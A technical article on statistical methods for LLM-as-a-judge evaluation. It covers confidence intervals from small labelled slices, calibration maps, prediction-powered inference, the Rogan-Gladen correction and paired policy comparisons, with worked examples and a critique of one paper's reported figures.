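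Bootstrap intervals can have poor coverage in extreme cases. Suppose a system passes 95% of tasks and an evaluator tests it on 15 of them. The system has a 46% chance of passing all 15. If it does, every bootstrap sample consists entirely of passes, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate. Coverage therefore can't exceed 54%, however many bootstrap samples the evaluator draws.

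A small labelled slice has the same weakness, even when the judge has scored thousands of responses. The base policy in the MBPP programming experiment has a pass rate of 87.4%, so about one in five random slices of 12 labels would contain no failures. With such a slice, the calibration map would predict a pass for every response, however widely the judge scores varied, and all three methods would report no uncertainty. The evaluator needs more labels, or an interval designed for proportions near 0 or 1.

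Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items or fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo chose 15 partly because that is where false positives become hardest to control without losing too much power to detect real differences. The package corrects for the judge's errors with a form of prediction-powered inference that puts an adjustable weight on the judge's scores. With few labels, an estimate of the best weight is very noisy, so evalstats shrinks the estimate towards a more stable target and accounts for its remaining uncertainty.

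Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between judge scores and human labels should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judge in the public Arena sample is below that cutoff, at 0.15. A corrected estimate from it is still valid, but the gain in precision is small, and with a few dozen labels, estimating the calibration map reduces it further.

The *CJE* package is more permissive. It calibrates with as few as four labelled prompts, though its stated practical minimum is 10 and it recommends labelling at least 20 random responses per policy. With fewer than four labelled prompts, it returns only the raw judge average, marked as uncalibrated. A variance estimate from 10 labels is unstable, so 20 is safer to plan with, though still low for pass/fail labels.

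### From the bootstrap back to a formula

Landesberg's paper advises readers to "always use bootstrap inference" with the augmented estimator, but the *CJE* software now uses the bootstrap only on request. According to its documentation, the default method calculates intervals analytically, groups the data by prompt, and includes the uncertainty from fitting the calibration map to a limited number of labels.

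The documentation reports a corrected rerun of the Arena benchmark with these default intervals, covering 25 combinations of sample size and label fraction with 50 seeds each. Coverage was 93.9% for the score-only map and 95.6% with response length added, compared with 85.0% and 86.1% for the same two estimators in the paper's main results table. The rerun suggests that a formula accounting for label noise works about as well as thousands of refits, at least with GPT-5's fairly continuous labels. These figures are averages, so coverage could still be low in the smallest settings.

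The evidence from human labels is much more limited. On the HealthBench medical data, when the package used only 5% of the labels, the calibrated estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points of the value from all of them. This was a single random draw, so it can't be used to estimate coverage.

The package is also changing quickly. pepy.tech's *cje-eval* page listed version 0.9.4, released on 3 November 2026, as the latest, while the current documentation specifies 0.11.0 or later. Anyone reporting an interval computed with the package should include the version number.

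### Intervals for the difference between two policies

An evaluator usually wants to know whether one policy is better than another. One way to find out is to subtract the two policies' contributions prompt by prompt and use the average and standard deviation of these differences. This is better than checking whether the policies' intervals overlap, because both policies answered the same prompts and share much of their error.

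The uncertainty in the difference between two policies depends on whether their labeled responses are to the same prompts. A hard prompt tends to lower both policies' labels, so their residuals on the same prompt are often positively correlated. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.21 and the evaluator labels 250 responses from each policy. If the labels are on different prompts, they contribute a standard error of 0.019 to the difference. If they are on the same prompts and the residuals have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 0.013, as it would if the evaluator labeled twice as many responses on different prompts.

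Subtracting one policy's estimate from another's can give a badly wrong standard error when both use a calibration map fitted to the same labels. The residual correction is then identical for both and cancels, so the standard error treats the map as known. But the map's error does not cancel completely, because the policies have different judge scores.

Suppose the second policy from the three-score example, which is better by 0.01, changes only the 5% of scores that rise from middle to high.

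| How the evaluator calculates the standard error of the difference | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine the two policies' standard errors as if independent | 0.018 |
| Subtract prompt by prompt, map treated as known | 0.0006 |
| Subtract prompt by prompt, including the map's uncertainty | 0.0020 |

With the first calculation, the evaluator would miss a real improvement of almost five standard errors. The second would give a nominal 95% interval with coverage of about 45%. Refitting the map in each bootstrap sample gives the third, provided the evaluator records the difference between the policies in each sample and takes percentiles of those differences.

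Landesberg's formula for the smallest detectable difference makes the first mistake because it assumes two independent estimates with equal standard errors. It multiplies that standard error by about 4. Here the formula gives 0.05 as the smallest difference that can be detected with 80% probability, but the paired comparison can detect a difference of 0.006 with the same probability. Evaluators who use the formula can therefore plan much larger studies than they need.

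In a small invented example from the *CJE* documentation, a production system and a candidate each answer 20 prompts, and only 10 of the production system's responses have labels. The package estimates the production system's value at 0.786 and the candidate's at 0.824. The paired difference is 0.038, with an interval from −0.027 to 0.102. The margin is about ±0.065, but would have been ±0.107 if the estimates had been treated as independent.

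The candidate's interval is narrower than the production system's, even though the candidate has no labels. According to the documentation, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the borrowed calibration map is wrong for the candidate. The package therefore also reports the size of calibration error that would erase the difference between the two systems, which is 0.038 here. For the same reason, it would not report a winner here even if the paired interval excluded zero.

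Paired tests on raw judge scores can produce false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many numerical measures of agreement, this risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant difference that was entirely false. A small bias in favour of one policy can make a comparison wrong even when the scores match well overall, which is what agreement measures describe.

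Comparing many policies also raises the risk of false positives. Five policies make ten pairs, and each additional pair tested makes it more likely that at least one interval will exclude zero by chance. Evalstats widens its pairwise intervals to allow for this and groups statistically indistinguishable policies into bands. Landesberg recommends controlling the expected share of findings that are false, but only when there are more than five candidate policies. The *p*-values in the *CJE* package's standard summary are unadjusted, so a user who compares all ten pairs has to correct them separately.

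## Other corrections for judge error compared

For pass/fail labels, there are two well-known alternatives to a learned calibration map. One is to estimate how often the judge errs on good and on bad responses, then use those error rates to solve for the true pass rate. The other is to subtract the judge's average error on the labelled slice from its overall pass rate. Both remove the judge's bias if the slice is a random sample, though their precision can differ greatly. If the slice is not random, they go wrong under different conditions.

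### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. For an LLM judge, it needs the judge's accuracy on good responses, $q_1$, and on bad ones, $q_0$, which statisticians call its *sensitivity* and *specificity*. As before, a judge passes a share $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ of all responses when the true pass rate is $\theta$. Solving for $\theta$ and replacing each quantity with its estimate gives

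$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}.$$

The judge's verdicts on the unlabelled responses supply $\hat p$, and the labelled slice supplies the two error rates.

The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. At $J = 0.6$, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.017. Landesberg reports a $J$ of only 0.05 for a judge of computer code, which would turn the same error into 0.20.

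The corrected estimate still has a small bias because the error rates it uses are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee and colleagues, considers a judge that is right with probability $q$ on both kinds of response, and a slice with equal numbers of each. The corrected estimate is less biased than the raw average once the slice has roughly $2q/(2q-1)^2$ labels or more. That is about 9 labels for a judge that is right 70% of the time, 30 at 60% and 110 at 55%.

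### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. It averages the judge's scores over the unlabelled responses and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar S_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bigl(\bar S_{\text{labelled}} - \bar Y_{\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

With random labels the result is unbiased at any sample size, and nobody has to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

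A tuned version, *PPI++*, from the same year, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta(\lambda) = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\bigl(\bar S_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar S_{\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the formula is the average of the labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The estimate is most precise when $\lambda$ is the slope from a linear regression of labels on judge scores, shrunk slightly because the number of unlabelled responses is finite. Arawjo's evalstats package uses an adjustable weight of this kind.

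*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen and colleagues, points out that PPI, PPI++ and a learned calibration map share one formula, the augmented estimator, and differ only in how they predict the label from the score $s$. PPI uses $s$ itself as the prediction, PPI++ uses $\lambda s$, and a learned map uses an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s]$. Adding a constant to the prediction does not change the final estimate, so PPI++ in effect fits a straight line.

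For pass/fail verdicts, a straight line is always enough, because the judge has only two possible scores and a line can pass through any two points. In large samples, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is therefore as precise as the efficient estimator, which has the lowest possible variance. With graded scores, using a line can reduce precision somewhat, as in the earlier simulation of a judge with three ratings.

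### A worked case

Suppose 60% of a policy's responses are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge therefore passes 66% of responses, and $J = 0.6$. The evaluator has only the judge's verdicts for 5,000 responses, and both verdicts and labels for another 250, drawn at random.

On average the slice will contain 150 good responses and 100 bad ones. The variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is then

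$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{5{,}000} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{100} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{150}\right] = \frac{0.000045 + 0.000336 + 0.000216}{0.36} = 0.00166,$$

so its standard error is 0.041. Averaging the 250 labels and ignoring the judge gives a variance of $0.24/250 = 0.00096$ and a standard error of 0.031. In this case the correction is less precise than having no judge at all.

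PPI's standard error depends mainly on the variance of the difference between verdict and label. The judge is wrong on 18% of responses and its pass rate is 0.06 too high, so that variance is $0.18 - 0.06^2 = 0.176$. Dividing by 250 and adding 0.000045 for the unlabelled verdicts gives 0.00075, or a standard error of 0.027, compared with 0.025 for the efficient estimator.

The same formulas give these standard errors for a worse judge and a better one:

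| Estimator | Right on 60% of good and bad | Right on 90% of good, 70% of bad | Right on 95% of good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.159 | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| Labels alone | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| PPI | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Efficient (PPI++ or learned map) | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the judge is excellent. With a poor judge, Rogan-Gladen is nearly useless and plain PPI is also worse than ignoring the judge, while the efficient estimator gives the judge very little weight.

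Rogan-Gladen does so badly because it takes the judge's error rates from the slice but discards the share of good responses there, which is itself a valid estimate of $\theta$. Suppose the slice happens to contain 160 good responses instead of 150, while the judge's error rates in it are exactly 10% and 30%. The labels alone then give 0.640, PPI gives 0.616, a learned map gives 0.625, and Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.600.

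Rogan-Gladen is closer in that example because the only chance deviation was in the number of good responses. Chance deviations in the error rates are just as likely, and dividing by $J$ magnifies them. In large samples, the efficient estimator is equivalent to a weighted average of the labels-only and Rogan-Gladen estimates, whose errors are nearly independent. The best weights are inversely proportional to the two variances, here 63% and 37%. They give $0.63\times0.640 + 0.37\times0.600 = 0.625$, the same estimate as the learned map. The variance of this average, $1/(1/0.00096 + 1/0.00166) = 0.00061$, exactly equals that of the efficient estimator.

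### How the methods rank with random labels

Chen and colleagues prove that this ranking holds in general for pass/fail labels. If the slice is random and the judge is better than chance, PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The efficient estimator, optimally tuned PPI++ and maximum likelihood (which fits $\theta$, $q_0$ and $q_1$ jointly to all the data) share the lowest variance. The theorem does not rank PPI against using the labels alone, and the table shows that either can be more precise.

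Their simulations used 2,000 responses with 20, 100 or 200 labels, true rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and judges with sensitivities and specificities of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Each setting had 1,000 repetitions and nominal 90% intervals. All the corrected methods had roughly the right coverage, though Rogan-Gladen's was often too high with few labels. For judges equally accurate on good and bad responses, the PPI++ and efficient intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When that accuracy was 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient ones.

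With 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was also noticeably biased. A slice that small may contain only three good responses, and the estimated sensitivity is then typically off by 0.3.

The paper's test on real data is less encouraging for LLM judges. It used human votes on Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and their estimated $J$ ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled slice and repeated this 1,000 times. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals:

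| Method | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | Close to 90% |

The comparison omits the estimate from the labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, an ordinary 90% interval is 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the best corrected intervals were slightly wider than the one the evaluator would have gotten without a judge. In theory, an efficient estimator does no worse than the labels alone in large samples, but that guarantee doesn't carry over to a few dozen labels and a weak judge.

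The lay summary for the ICML 2026 version describes calibration as "often, though not always" more reliable than modelling the judge's error rates, for the same number of human labels. The theorem has no exceptions when labels are random, and the exceptions that matter in practice come from non-random labels.

### Intervals and label allocation for Rogan-Gladen

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen despite its higher variance. Their interval uses the variance formula from the worked case, so it includes the uncertainty from both samples. To improve coverage in small samples, they add one imaginary correct verdict and one error to each of the two groups of labels. They also adjust the judge's pass rate in a similar way, shift the centre of the interval slightly, and cut off any part below 0 or above 1.

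They simulated a judge with the worked case's sensitivity and specificity, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true pass rates, the corrected 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage. Intervals from the raw pass rate almost never covered the true rate unless it was near 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel. On Chatbot Arena win rates for six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals had 95–99% coverage and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

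Lee and colleagues also ask when using a judge improves on the labels alone, which give an unbiased estimate. With unlimited verdicts and a judge equally accurate on good and bad responses, Rogan-Gladen can beat the labels only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it does so when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

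That threshold is a property of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and we can infer little about the judges from it. With enough labels for tuning, an efficient estimator can gain some precision from any judge that is better than chance.

Another proposal in the paper is to choose how many good and how many bad responses go into the slice. The evaluator labels a pilot sample of perhaps ten of each, estimates both error rates, and then aims for

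$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good responses. More labels go to the kind of response whose error rate contributes more to the uncertainty. In simulations this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

An equal split is a weak baseline, though. The table below applies the variance formula to the judge from the worked case, with 250 labels and 5,000 further verdicts.

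| True pass rate | Equal split | Lee and colleagues' allocation | Expected counts in a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

A random sample does about as well as the adaptive one because it contains more of whichever kind of response is common. At a true rate of 90%, the random sample is slightly better, because the adaptive sample's allocation rule is an approximation for judges that rarely err.

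Adaptive allocation also has drawbacks. Because the evaluator chooses the number of good responses in the slice, their share no longer gives information about $\theta$, so PPI and learned maps can't be used in their usual form. Selecting responses by label is also hard before they have been labeled, and selecting them by the judge's verdict instead distorts the error rates the slice is supposed to measure.

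The method also handles more categories than pass and fail. It replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each verdict to items in each true category, then inverts that table. If the judge's errors depend on something observable, such as response length, the conference poster suggests correcting within each length group and then averaging the results. Each group then needs enough labeled examples of every category, which quickly becomes expensive.

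### When the labelled slice has a different share of good responses

The better reason to use Rogan-Gladen is that it can remain valid when the share of good responses differs between the labelled set and the responses under evaluation. The shares may differ because evaluators often reuse a labelled set for later models, or deliberately include many failures in it to study the judge. If the judge treats good responses the same way in both sets, and does the same for bad responses, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same in both. But the probability that a response is good *given* the judge's verdict changes with the share of good responses.

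A learned map consists of those probabilities. PPI has a milder form of the problem, because the judge's average error also depends on the mix of good and bad responses. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% among the evaluated responses and varied it from 25% to 75% in the slice. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI, the learned map and the labels alone did not.

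Conversely, a new policy's bad responses may be more persuasive, which lowers the judge's specificity. The table shows what each method would estimate on average if the evaluator had labels only from the policy in the worked case, whose true rate is 60%.

| Estimator | New policy is better (true rate 70%) | New policy is equally good, but specificity falls to 0.6 (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
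| Learned map | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| PPI | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The judge's pass rate rises in both cases, and the rise alone doesn't show whether the responses improved or the judge became more lenient. Rogan-Gladen attributes all of the rise to better responses. The learned map attributes little of it to them, so it misses most of a real improvement but is less inflated when the judge becomes more lenient. Only labels on the new policy's responses can show which assumption holds.

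In the first case, the learned map recovers 38% of the true difference between the policies, the same share of the label variance that this judge's verdicts explain. The two shares are equal whenever the judge's behaviour given the label stays the same. Under that assumption, if a judge's verdicts explained 15% of the label variance, a borrowed map would recover only 15% of a real improvement.

Landesberg tested Lee and colleagues' claim on human preferences between pairs of Arena responses, where response A won about 51% of the time. When response A won 30% of the labelled slice, CJE's estimate was too low by 0.14. When it won 70%, the estimate was too high by 0.14. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007 in absolute value throughout. Landesberg calls this "a genuine advantage" for evaluators who can't control how the labelled set was collected.

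### How much better is CJE than Rogan-Gladen?

Landesberg claims a very large advantage for CJE when the labelled and evaluated pairs match. The comparison used 9,999 Arena preference pairs, three target policies and gpt-4o-mini as the judge, with an average $J$ of 0.41. CJE used the judge's continuous score. Rogan-Gladen requires a binary verdict, so Landesberg converted the score to verdicts at several thresholds and kept the best.

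| Method | Root-mean-square error | Coverage of 95% interval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJE | 0.004 | 96.4% | ±0.015 |
| Rogan-Gladen, threshold 0.5 | 0.063 | 95.6% | ±0.135 |
| Rogan-Gladen, threshold 0.6 (best) | 0.061 | 98.9% | ±0.136 |

Landesberg attributes CJE's 93% lower error to the division by $J$ and to the information lost by thresholding. Both effects are real but much too small to produce a reduction that large.

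The labels record which response won, so their variance is about 0.25. A judge with a $J$ of 0.41 reduces the unexplained variance to roughly 0.2. If a random subset of $n_L$ pairs is labelled, the standard error can't be much below $\sqrt{0.2/n_L}$, so a standard error of 0.004 would take $0.2/0.004^2 = 12{,}500$ labels. The experiment had only 9,999 pairs. If the target was the average over those pairs, labelling all of them would leave no error, and the requirement drops to about 5,600 labels, more than half of the data.

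Rogan-Gladen's error of 0.061 suggests a far smaller slice. For a judge with this $J$ and evenly split labels, that error is expected with about 330 labels. A calibrated estimate from the same number of labels should have an error of about 0.025, which is lower by a factor of about $1/J = 2.4$, or around 60%.

If the difference came from the continuous score being more informative than the verdict, the score would have to explain about 98% of the variance in the labels, and a score that good would give almost perfect verdicts at some threshold. In Landesberg's own shift test, a shift of about 0.2 in the share of wins caused a bias of 0.14, which by the rule above suggests that the score explains only about a quarter to a third of the variance.

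The design of the labelled slice might account for part of the gap. If Landesberg fixed the slice's share of wins to match the full dataset, CJE had an unfair advantage, because an isotonic map preserves the slice's average label and CJE would have started from almost the right answer. Rogan-Gladen does not use the slice's share, so it would have gained nothing. In a real evaluation, the full dataset's share is unknown. The paper does not say whether the slice was random or balanced, or how many labels it had. The shift test did set the share deliberately, so a balanced slice is plausible. But a balanced slice would not explain the gap on its own, because an error of 0.004 would still require around 2,500 labels.

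The figures in the CJE row are also inconsistent with each other. An interval of ±0.015 is almost four times the typical error of 0.004 on either side, so coverage should be over 99.9% if the errors are roughly normal, but it is listed as 96.4%. In the main Arena benchmark, Landesberg subtracts an allowance for sampling noise in the oracle average before reporting errors. The same adjustment here would make 0.004 an understatement, but the paper doesn't mention one for this comparison.

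A more believable figure comes from the shift test's control condition, in which the slice and the evaluated pairs had the same share of wins. CJE's error there was 0.009, 72% lower than Rogan-Gladen's 0.032. That reduction is still somewhat larger than the theory predicts, and the same question about the slice applies. With a random slice and a judge of this quality, an evaluator can reasonably expect a calibrated estimate to have less than half of Rogan-Gladen's error, but not to improve on it fifteenfold.
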